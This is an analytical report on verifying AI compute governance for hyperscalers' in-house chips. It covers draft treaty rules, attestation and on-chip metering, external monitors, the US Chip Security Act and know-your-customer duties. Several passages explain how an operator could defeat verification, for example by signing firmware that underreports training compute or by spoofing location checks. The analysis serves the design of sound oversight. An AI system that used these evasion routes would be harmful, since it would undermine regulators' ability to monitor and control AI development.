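Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned amount of training, assuming the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their peak speed. On the same assumptions, one full Ironwood pod would need about 13 hours.

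A large Google data center could stay where it is, under Google's ownership, but the draft would change how Google runs it:

- Within 120 days the government would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days.
- The coalition's technical body would need 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, even within the country, and would have to approve it.
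- A broken or retired chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction.
- For training runs that need approval, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began. The technical body would have access to the code and data.
- Verification of how the chips are used would be continuous. If it could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

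The tools for that continuous verification include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and features on the chips. The operator would also declare what work the chips are doing, and the technical body could rerun some of that work to check the declaration.

Scher and colleagues would rely on people at the site until something better exists, because they believe that owners could bypass monitoring on current hardware or decline to install new firmware. They consider two to five years the most relevant estimate for developing chip-level features that could withstand a state's attempts to defeat them. Once mature, those features would allow remote monitoring and fewer inspections.

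The proposal is extreme, and its authors concede that the political will for it does not exist. The training limit is below the compute used for some existing models, including DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, its authors doubted that running existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By that reasoning, once finished models can do a substantial part of AI research, an agreement also has to control inference, which is harder to verify than training.

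A milder plan, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would set a threshold of computation above which developers face strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the developers' models, information security and governance. These duties fall on the developer, but at Google the developer is also the cloud operator.

Harack and colleagues focus more on whether states could check such rules at all, and conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on computation in data centers but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. In their scheme, equipment in the data center produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix which data and programs the operator used without revealing them. The operator later supplies the real data to a neutral data center that both states help build and guard. Software that both states have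 inspected checks the data against the codes and the agreed rules, and only the result leaves the building.

The codes could come from confidential-computing features already in some chips, or from new devices attached to the network. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers existing confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

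Harack and colleagues are doubtful about adding new features to the chips, partly because of the delay and partly because a foreign state could not rule out a hidden function. Nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Devices outside the chip might be ready after several months of focused work.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, also treat on-chip features as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are devices that intercept network traffic, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. On-chip features offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but the verifier may not trust the supplier, which for an in-house chip is also the operator under inspection.

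Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared computing from finding undeclared computing. For a hyperscaler's largest sites, checking what they do is probably harder than finding them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, about half of a full Ironwood pod. A foreign state would then know that the data center existed but not what it was running, and none of the six layers can establish that with confidence today. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the hardware layers until much more research is done, and the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

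Domestic duties on operators could still support a treaty. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a foreign state or international body inspects the activity itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on an intermediary such as a national regulator. Under an indirect system, a US agency would check Google and an international body would check the agency, much as international bodies oversee national aviation authorities. The inspected state would probably prefer this system because it protects secrets, while the inspecting state would prefer direct access because it gives more reliable information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that many treaty verification mechanisms also work for domestic regulation, so some equipment could serve both purposes.

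In the table below, independent assurance means evidence that does not depend on the operator's honesty. It could come from an inspector or a power sensor as well as from a chip.

| Target | What the verifier fears | Operator's position | Effect of in-house custody on the risk | Need for assurance independent of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler or thief | Chips reach a barred buyer | Ally | Lowers it | Low: an inventory and occasional checks |
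| Tenant | Barred or unreported use of rented chips | Usually an ally, less so with a major partner | Lowers it compared with a sale | Low to moderate: higher for close partners |
| Insider or intruder | Stolen models, altered firmware or unapproved jobs | Ally, but may miss or play down a breach | Mixed: fewer companies involved, but more power for one insider | Moderate: outside security checks |
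| Operator | Unreported or forbidden training | Suspect | Raises it | High: the regulator can use legal powers and inspections |
| Operator's government | A treaty violation that state and company hide together | Suspect, or under orders from one | Raises it | Very high: the foreign state needs evidence it can check for itself |

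## What could a feature on an operator's own chip prove, and to whom?

Hyperscalers have already built a good deal of attestation into their servers, mainly to reassure customers and keep intruders out. Other governance features depend on attestation, because a location reply or a meter reading is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it and the firmware that produces it. An attestation from a TPU can prove quite a lot to Google and its tenants, but much less to someone who suspects Google.

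### How attestation works

Attestation starts in the factory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the procedure for Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip companies can build into their products. During testing, the tester permanently burns a secret unique to each chip into that chip's fuses. The chip derives a pair of keys from the secret, keeps the private key, and sends the tester the public key in a certificate request. A protected signing machine confirms that the request came from that chip and then signs the certificate. Anyone who trusts the signing machine's owner can then recognize the chip.

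The chip measures its software every time it starts. The first code to run is permanent, and nobody can alter it after manufacture. Before loading the next layer of code, it computes that layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes. The next layer does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. A protected register combines the fingerprints as they arrive:

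new register value = hash(old register value, fingerprint of the next layer)

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so an altered layer cannot erase the record that it was loaded.

The verifier then sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The device puts the nonce and the register values into a message and signs it with a key that traces back to a trusted certificate. The nonce stops an operator from recording a good reply, changing the software and then replaying the reply. Amazon's format makes the nonce optional, so a verifier using that format has to require it.

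Finally, the verifier checks the reply. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* tells customers to follow the chain of certificates from the signing key to a root certificate, confirm that each is in date and check the signature on the message. The customer can then compare the register values with a list of approved ones. A match shows that a device with a known key started with approved software, but not which jobs the software ran afterwards or how many other machines the operator has.

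### What the four chip families already carry

Google's servers contain Titan, a security chip that sits between a machine's boot memory and the processors that start from it. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) also describes Caliptra as a way to measure the firmware on processors, including TPUs.

Google has gone furthest with Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on private data from users' phones. According to *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google extended its security hardware to the TPU starting with Trillium, the sixth generation. A TPU server must pass attestation before it can handle private data. It proves its identity with a key from the factory, and Google's systems compare its measurements with internal reference values. The server gets the credentials it needs to communicate with the other servers only after these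 checks. Administrators cannot log in and run their own programs.

TPU servers already go through nearly every step of attestation, but Google does the checking. Google also publishes the hashes of the service's application programs in a public ledger before they handle any traffic. When Google launched the service in November 2025, it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

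Amazon's equivalent is Nitro, a set of cards and chips in each server that handle security and outside connections. The main card, the Nitro Controller, checks its own code first and holds the server's main processors in reset until it has also checked their firmware (AWS, *The components of the Nitro System*). Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary behind Trainium, also designs the Nitro hardware. Amazon has said that no employee can reach the data customers send to an accelerator, and AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as including Trainium in that promise.

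Since September 2025, tenants have been able to check part of this themselves. AWS lets a tenant prepare a software image, calculate its measurement, and release encryption keys only to a rented machine that reports the same measurement (AWS, 2025). The service covers machines with AI chips.

However, the signed reply doesn't cover the layer that Amazon controls. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that the two registers for the earliest boot code always hold constant values, so that Amazon can update this code safely. None of the listed registers is specifically for an accelerator's firmware, either. Both gaps are acceptable to a tenant who wants to know that its own software is intact, but a regulator can't use the reply to find out what Amazon's code is doing on a Trainium server.

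Microsoft puts a security chip of its own design in every new Azure server. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, describes the chip as a vault that keeps cryptographic keys away from the rest of the machine. Microsoft also developed Caliptra with AMD, Google and Nvidia, but it is unclear whether the company's AI chip contains a Caliptra block. Microsoft's *Maia 200* attributes the AI chip's security and telemetry to its integration with Azure's management software.

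Even less information is public about Meta's MTIA chips. Meta (2026) says it developed the family in close partnership with Broadcom. Meta has no tenants to reassure, so it has had less reason to publish details of the chips' security hardware.

### What governance would still need

The hardware in these servers can establish which program started. A limit on training also requires a reliable figure for how much computing the program did, so the chip would need a counter that survives a restart and that the firmware cannot reset. O'Gara and colleagues list other parts that a full system might need, including a secure clock, a protected power source and a casing that resists or reveals tampering.

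Ansari compares several ways to build a meter. One spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each tracking an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each is exposed on the chip's surface.

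Another design puts a "guarantee processor" in a protected enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to harden than 10,000 blocks, but a single successful attack would defeat it. Researchers don't yet know how much it would slow the chip. Ansari suggests adapting existing counters for domestic rules on cooperative cloud companies and saving the enclosed processor for cases that need more assurance.

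A verifier also can't learn much about a training run on thousands of chips from a reading of one, because it needs to know which chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips so that only chips with the right keys can exchange data. A record of which chips held the keys would then indicate the size of the cluster.

Some of these additions would conflict with the privacy that cloud companies sell. Google designed Private AI Compute to discard a user's data at the end of each session. An operator could still count total operations without keeping that data, but a verifier would need it to rerun a sample of past work.

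### One company at every link

In 2025 Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), clearly illustrates the problem with self-issued attestation. It concludes that Google has robustly limited the risk of exposing private data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so."

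A central Google system called Borg Prime checks each server's attestation and issues a signed token to those that pass. Other servers rely on the token rather than checking the attestation again. Google could make Borg Prime issue tokens to a server running altered software, and the rest of the system would accept that server.

Anderson and colleagues argue that whoever designs and builds a chip can always add a hidden way to extract the data it works on, because the chip has to see that data. In theory, Google could avoid this by computing on encrypted data or splitting each job among several independent companies. Those methods can currently handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but AI inference takes millions to billions of times as much computation.

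The consultants worried about leaks of private data, whereas a regulator would worry about false reports. But the reports would depend on the same chain. The table shows who controls each link for a merchant chip and for an in-house chip.

| Link in the chain | Nvidia H100 in a Google data center | TPU in Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the chip | Nvidia | Google, with a design partner |
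| Vouches for the device's key | Nvidia | Google |
| Signs the firmware | Nvidia | Google |
| Runs the server | Google | Google |
| Checks the reply | The tenant can | Google |

Suppose Google had to report its training runs and wanted to hide one. With H100s, it would need Nvidia's help or a way to defeat Nvidia's security. With TPUs, it could write firmware that reported a lower figure, sign it and add the firmware's measurement to the approved list. The chip's report would pass every check because the signature would be genuine, even though the figure was false. The report would therefore prove about as much as a signed letter from Google. Such a letter has legal value, because a company can face penalties for signing a false statement, but a regulator could get one without special hardware.

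In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Amazon's Wilson (2026) told a conference that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". He listed reasons to trust Amazon, including contract terms, a 2023 review by NCC Group and a machine-checked proof of 330,000 lines. The proof is impressive, but it covers the separation between tenants' virtual machines, not whether Amazon would report its own computing honestly.

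### What self-issued attestation is still good for

Most of the people who might abuse a chip do not control the chain behind it. If a thief steals a TPU server, Google can revoke the server's key, and Google's other systems can then reject it. A tenant who managed to alter a server's firmware would probably lose access to the machine soon, because AWS removes a server from service as soon as the Nitro Controller detects a change at start-up.

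Google was mainly guarding against rogue employees, and Anderson and colleagues expect the design to protect users well against them. Google manages Borg Prime, its store of keys and the TPU hardware under separate procedures, so no single insider can compromise them enough to extract data. The same separation would protect a usage log from an engineer trying to hide an unapproved job.

Attestation also makes it harder for a dishonest company to falsify its usage records. If servers sign the records automatically, a manager can't simply edit a spreadsheet. Somebody has to write altered firmware, somebody else has to approve it, and a person with access to the signing key has to release it. Any of them could refuse or go to the authorities. A public ledger like Google's adds another risk, because an investigator who found a program missing from it would have evidence of a cover-up.

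Attestation makes fraud harder to start, but it does little to limit the scale of fraud unless someone outside the company checks firmware updates. Forging paper records for 100,000 machines takes far more work than forging them for ten, whereas a company that has signed firmware that makes false reports can install it on the whole fleet with almost no extra work. The fraud would also depend on a few decisions by identifiable people, which helps a domestic regulator more than a foreign state.

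### What it would cost to bring in someone else

Existing designs already let more than one party vouch for a device. CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra-based devices separate certificate slots for the vendor, the owner and the tenant. For OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, *Device Attestation* similarly distinguishes the identity that the chip's creator vouches for from the one that its owner can vouch for. An operator can also add its own secret when a chip arrives. The Open Compute Project recommends basing the device's identity partly on that secret, so that someone who stole the factory's secret could not impersonate the device.

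These arrangements protect a buyer from problems at the factory. They do little on an in-house chip when the same company fills both the vendor's slot and the owner's. A regulator or an international body could take a slot of its own. It would need a signing machine, a register of keys and a procedure for canceling them, all of which would be fairly cheap. But it would also have to be sure that each key was inside a real TPU, not in a program imitating one. To check this, it would probably need a person or a trusted machine at the test site when the chip requested its certificate.

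Even then, a genuine chip with a regulator's certificate would still run Google's firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if enough of a preset group of parties have approved it. This would slow security work. If a regulator took a week to review an urgent repair, a known flaw could stay unpatched across the fleet for that week. An emergency exception would solve this, but a company that wanted to avoid review would have an incentive to declare emergencies.

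The verifier can also have an outsider check the reply. NCC Group (2025) examined a setup for Confidential Space, a Google service for sensitive computing jobs, in which Intel checks the attestation and Amazon provides the storage. It found that this setup removed the need to "place implicit trust in Google". Intel can check the attestation because its own processors produce the evidence. For a TPU, an outside checker would depend on Google to say what a correct reply looks like.

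Apple has obtained a similar division of control. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, June 2026) describes how Google's cloud would host part of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running AI on its users' data. Google's Titan chip anchors the start-up process, but Intel processors and Nvidia Blackwell chips protect the data while it is in use. Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it. Google does not list TPUs among the hardware for this work. A regulator could ask for the same mix of suppliers, but that would mean asking Google to run the work on another company's accelerator.

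Publishing designs is the easiest remedy because much of the work is already done. Caliptra is open-source, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) reports that outside reviewers have audited its circuit design, permanent code and firmware under OCP SAFE, a program that Microsoft and Google set up with the Open Compute Project in 2023. According to Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems*, approved reviewers examine a product and issue endorsements that others can verify. In 2026, Microsoft published the firmware of its Azure security chip and an audit report. The company says regulators can check cryptographically that approved hardware and firmware are in place.

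A root of trust is small enough for people to review thoroughly. Kelly puts the current Caliptra design at about 1.64 million logic gates. At a typical four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors excluding memory, or roughly one for every 12,000 on an H100. A company could therefore publish the root of trust, which signs statements, and keep the rest of its accelerator secret.

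The main limitation is that the rest of the chip's design is secret. Caliptra can sign a figure for how much computing the chip has done, but that figure has to come from circuits elsewhere on the chip. A published design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

During manufacture, an inspector at the plant could compare the design files with the published version, watch the testers burn secrets into the fuses and take finished chips away for examination. Sampling would work well against a company that altered only some of its chips. If 1 percent of a batch were altered, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one altered chip. A function hidden in the master design would be in every chip sampled, but the inspector might never find it among billions of transistors.

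Placing the guarantee processor on the accelerator's own die would make this job a little easier. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single printing pattern would then produce both, so a company could not easily divert some accelerators before the guarantee processor was added. Inspection would still be a considerable burden, because Google's suppliers in Asia would have to admit government inspectors to some of the most closely guarded factories in the world, and Google would lose the chips that the inspectors cut open. Factory inspections would also not cover the millions of chips already in service.

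The verifier could instead leave the accelerator unchanged and attach a separate monitoring device. Petrie and Aarne describe several versions, including a power sensor, a card in a spare server slot and a replacement for the network card. They favor replacing the network card because all data passing between the accelerator and the network would go through the new one. The verifier would not have to trust the accelerator's internal workings, and a third party could probably build the card without the chip designer's help.

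An external device is easier to disconnect or bypass than a circuit on the chip, so it needs a sealed enclosure around it and the accelerator. For checking past work, the enclosure only has to show whether someone has tampered with it. To guarantee future behavior, it would also have to disable the accelerator permanently if someone broke in.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation and 20 percent if leaders strongly supported the scheme. For a $10 billion data center, that would be $100 million to $200 million, $500 million and $2 billion.

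TPUs are harder to monitor because the chips in a pod exchange most of their data over Google's own direct links, which bypass the servers' network cards. A monitor on those cards would record training data going in, finished models coming out, and traffic between pods, but it would miss the exchanges among chips inside a pod, which are the best evidence of how large a training run is. Monitoring the direct links would require a device made for that network, and the verifier would need Google's help to design it.

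## Would the US Chip Security Act reach a chip that is never sold?

The Chip Security Act, the leading American bill on chip-level governance, would have the Commerce Department require some way of checking whether advanced chips sent abroad have reached a forbidden country. That is far less than requiring a monitor on a pod's private links. The Act would cover a TPU that Google ships to its own data center in Finland, even though nobody has sold the chip, but not one that stays in Iowa. Google could probably comply by counting its chips and certifying the count, without adding anything to the hardware.

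### How far the bill has got

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, originally wanted regulators to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Foster as a cosponsor. It required tracking, but only a study of ways to disable smuggled chips. Two months later, a new draft removed disabling from the study.

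The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Supporters then looked for a larger bill to attach it to, and on June 28 Huizenga filed it as an amendment to the House version of the annual defense bill for 2027. By late August the Senate's version included the Act, and conservative groups were pressing House leaders to accept it (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*).

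*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to include the Act in the annual defense bill, and that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on December 3. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law. Negotiators were expected to release the final text within days. Until they do, Huizenga's June amendment is the best guide to the Act's wording.

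### Leaving the country is what counts

Every version of the bill applies to the same three events, defined in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. None of these requires a buyer, so a company can export a chip to itself.

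The Act identifies chips by their classification in the export rules, chiefly 3A090, the entry for advanced accelerators. Ironwood, a Google TPU, is far above the main performance threshold, so Google could not argue that the chip is too weak to be covered. The table applies the June wording to a TPU.

| Movement of the TPU | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in Iowa | No | No export takes place |
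| Google ships it from Iowa to its own site in Finland | Yes | It leaves the United States |
| A supplier ships it from Asia straight to Google's site in Finland | Probably | The trip is a reexport if US controls apply to the chip, as they do to many advanced chips made abroad with American technology |
| Google moves it between two of its own buildings in Finland | Probably not again | Google is still the end user |
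| Google hands it to another company in Finland | Yes | The end user changes |

Renting the Finnish TPU to a foreign customer over a network does not move any hardware, and a separate Commerce Department rule of November 2026 deals with remote access.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) made the domestic limit explicit by adding a line that the Act does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. The 2025 drafts had no such line, though their trigger already suggested the same limit.

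The limit leaves a gap for theft. Smuggling a stolen TPU from Virginia to China would be an export, but the Act would not have required a safeguard on the chip, since Google never planned to send it abroad.

It also limits what the government would learn. The June text would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the point is good. Even a compulsory record would omit the in-house chips in American data centers, which a treaty partner would probably ask about first.

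The text is less clear about who has to act, because the main requirement applies to the product and doesn't name who must secure it. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), an advocacy group's appeal to House members, described it as a duty on chip manufacturers. The June amendment tells Commerce to ask the public which categories of company should be responsible. For an exported H100, the candidates include Nvidia, the server maker and whoever ships the machine. Responsibility is much easier to assign for the TPU that Google sends to Finland, because Google designs, owns and uses it.

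Since July 2025, drafts of the Act have exempted companies that fabricate chips, unless they also design them. TSMC would therefore have no duty under the Act for the TPUs it makes, but the exemption doesn't cover Google, which designs them. It also wouldn't cover a hyperscaler that opened a factory to make its own chips, because the company would still be their designer. The June text keeps the exemption almost unchanged.

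### The trouble with "marketed"

Another clause from July 2025 might have exempted some in-house chips entirely. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement for the whole bill, did not call for safeguards on exported chips that were "not marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use." The drafters were probably thinking of powerful graphics cards for gamers, but a company also has no need to market a chip it builds for itself.

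Google would have struggled to claim an exemption under this wording even before it sold any TPUs, because it advertised them to cloud customers, and renting out time on a chip is arguably a way of marketing it. Meta would have had a better case, since it neither sold nor rented out the early MTIA. On a literal reading, the MTIA would have been exempt because it was not marketed, even though it was the chip most completely under its designer's control. Meta could then have sent it to a data center abroad without any safeguard under the Act, though ordinary export licensing would still have applied.

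Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) repeated the phrase when he first tried to attach the Act to a defense bill that August. His 2026 amendment changes it to "designed or marketed." This closes the gap, because Meta clearly designed MTIA for data centers, whether or not it marketed the chip that way. If negotiators restored the older phrase, it would again be unclear whether the Act covers MTIA.

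The table compares three of the texts. The May 2025 column follows the copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and bills (*Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025).

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for Commerce's main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the safeguard must do | Verify location | Verify location | Show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
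| Company certification listed as an option | No | Yes | Yes, with repair and disposal added |
| Link to data centers | None | "Marketed" for AI data centers | "Designed or marketed" |
| Fabricators exempt unless they also design | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explicit exclusion of chips in the United States | No | No | Yes |

The version that the House committee passed in March 2026 falls between the last two columns. Its main requirement, which Rehman quotes, already has the one-year deadline and the test of illegal diversion, and lists on-site audits as an option. The drafts before and after it both have the certification clause and the exemption for fabricators, so the committee's version very likely had them too.

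Two changes between March and June weakened the Act. The March text required safeguards "to the maximum extent practicable," while the June text ties them to what Commerce recommends in a report to Congress. The March text also required the final rule to make companies report when a safeguard could not confirm that a chip was still in legitimate hands. The June text says only that the rule "may" include this requirement. If Commerce left it out, a company that lost track of a hundred chips might not have to say so under the Act until its next periodic certification.

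### A signed count instead of a signal

The May 2025 bill required companies to outfit chips with a mechanism to verify their location. It defined "mechanism" broadly enough to include physical security, but gave little other detail about what would qualify. The July draft changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and added three examples: an audit or inventory at the place where the chips were supposed to be, a timed signal to a trusted server, and a periodic certification by a company headquartered in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that all its covered chips were accounted for.

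The certification counts only if Commerce determines that the company "verifiably certifies" its continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips. In the July 2025 text, that meant control over the chips and their operation. The June 2026 text adds control over disposal and repair, and the company must do or directly supervise any repairs. These additions cover the end of a chip's life, when diversion is easiest.

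Suppose Google had sent 50,000 TPUs to Finland. Its certification might report that 49,500 were in service, 300 were awaiting repair on site and 200 had been destroyed. Commerce could compare the total with shipping records. Google would also have to satisfy Commerce that it controlled the building, supervised the repairs and destroyed the discarded chips. It would not have to change the TPUs' circuits or firmware.

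This clause adds a duty for operators to a law about chips. Google could also use this option for Nvidia chips in the same building, because the clause depends on who controls the chips, not on who designed them. The option would be much harder to use after a sale, since Google could hardly certify continuous control of machines that a customer owned and kept in its own data center.

The clause is a sensible defense against smuggling, which Google wants to prevent anyway. But Google could truthfully certify that it had accounted for all 50,000 chips even if every one were running a forbidden training job. The Act isn't meant to limit training, so this is more a limit of the law's scope than a defect, but it means the certification is not evidence of what a data center is doing.

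The word "verifiably" matters because the clause does not require an outside auditor or a surprise visit, and the company itself certifies that it has the necessary control. Rehman similarly objects that merely "periodic" inspections under the audit option could give an owner time to move incriminating equipment, so some should be random or at very short notice. The same applies to checks on a certified count.

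The June text would give Commerce the powers to do better. Commerce could verify where exported chips are and who owns them, and demand information from anyone involved in their design, manufacture, sale or physical security. Violating the Act would count as violating the Export Control Reform Act, with the same penalties. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept Google's own statement of location for chips in Finland, but require timed signals to check the location of chips in places with a worse record of smuggling.

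Certification is also only one in a list of possible safeguards, and Commerce decides which ones are enough, so a company has no right to rely on it. The June amendment lets any entity that Commerce considers reliable sign the certification, but still requires an American company to certify its control. Read literally, this could let an independent auditor sign for Google's chips. Congress may have had trusted foreign operators in mind, in which case the proviso needs redrafting.

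### How well can a signal locate a chip?

The alternative to a company's count is a check on the chip itself. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. CSET found timed signals, or pings, and physical inspections the most feasible. It also found pings more robust than other ways of geolocating a chip, and than inventory software or inspections by video or mail. Pings become cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows.

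CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up on suspicious results, and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial." If the estimate Ansari cites is about right, the server network is a small part of that cost. Adapting firmware, keeping ownership records and sending inspectors abroad would probably cost more.

The benefits are also moderate. CSET expects location checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but it warns that serious shortcomings limit their value and have received too little attention. A ping can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to the CSET figure in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained network delay of about a third of a millisecond can add that much error.

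A location estimate that is off by 20 miles is good enough to tell whether a chip has gone from Finland to China, but not whether it has moved from Google's building to a warehouse across town. Google's inventory could show that, but only to someone who trusts Google's records.

CSET's ranking counts slightly against the certification clause, because a certifying company would depend on inventory tools, which CSET considers less robust than pings. But CSET is partly concerned about chips that change hands several times. It wants one body to know every chip's intended location so that responsibility does not get lost between owners. An in-house chip has one owner throughout, so that owner's inventory is more dependable than a reseller's.

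A company that checks its own chips still has a conflict of interest, so CSET would have a certified third party run the servers that send the pings and collect the results. For in-house chips abroad, Commerce could combine the two approaches by having Google certify the full count and an outside body ping a random sample. A company determined to lie could still defeat the check, but it would have to tamper with the chips' software as well as the inventory.

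CSET suggests letting companies choose their own method for a trial period, after which Commerce would decide whether to impose one. This is close to the Act's approach, and it gives hyperscalers a reason to show early that certification works.

### The industry's objections

Technology and semiconductor trade associations wrote to oppose the bill, arguing that location verification was untested and needed years of further review. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Act, quotes their demand that the technology first be "validated at a global deployment scale" and calls it a catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. The Center also points to working prototypes on H100s and to Nvidia's statement that software-based verification was "technically feasible to develop."

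The Center for AI Safety has the stronger argument, at least on finding out which country a chip is in. Nvidia privately told Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarized in November 2026. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to EconoTimes, the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips and uses server data and signal delays to check whether they are where they should be.

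That is a real deployment, but 100,000 chips is only about 3 percent of the Blackwells Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement. It is also unclear how well the tool works against owners who try to fool it, which is the part of the industry's objection that still has some force.

The argument that smuggling is too rare to justify the trouble no longer holds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

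Cybersecurity is a more lasting worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to the May 2025 bill on the grounds that a channel that reports on a chip may also give an attacker a way in. The sponsors have addressed much of this concern in the June text, which does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, limits on where a chip will work, hardware changes for location verification, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security. Audits and certifications don't need the new channel, so they also suit data centers that stay offline for security.

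The timetable is another concession, which Rehman suspects is due to industry pressure. If the June text became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by about July 2027, propose rules by September and issue final rules by December. A stronger set of safeguards might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, four years after the law passed. The gap between TPU generations has been much shorter than that.

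Google may not need the time, because Alphabet was already tracking its TPUs across all its data centers to guard against theft, two sources told Reuters in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. If so, Google built a location check into its in-house fleet without a law requiring it. For TPUs abroad, it is unclear whether Commerce will ask to see the results or accept a signed count.

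## Which duties on the operator could stand in for features on the chip?

An operator's signed count of its chips is a fair substitute for a location signal when the worry is smuggling. Duties on the operator can replace most other governance features too. A cloud company can check who its customers are, and cut one off, at least as well as a chip could. It can also guard its chips, though this doesn't help once a chip has been stolen. A duty to record computing is a poor substitute for metering on the chip, because when Google trains its own model, the duty produces only Google's account of the computing.

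### From banks to data centers

Banks have to establish who a customer is before they open an account, which is called know-your-customer, or KYC. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed the same duty for companies that rent out AI computing. They wanted to close a gap in US export controls, which barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips but let them rent those chips. The US government had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing provided over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

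Egan and Heim advised against banning these rentals outright. They thought a ban would take business from American cloud companies while China developed its own chips or found computing elsewhere. Renting also gives the regulator an advantage over exporting, because the operator can end a tenant's access. Nobody can recall an exported chip, and a buyer can combine individually harmless chips into a powerful cluster.

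The checks would apply to customers whose total computation exceeded a threshold, which the government would revise as training methods improved. The operator would collect information about these customers, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a government profile of high-risk customers.

Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might also monitor and record their in-house computing, but left the question for further research. They left out inference, which is the main use of Microsoft's Maia 200 and Google's TPU 8i.

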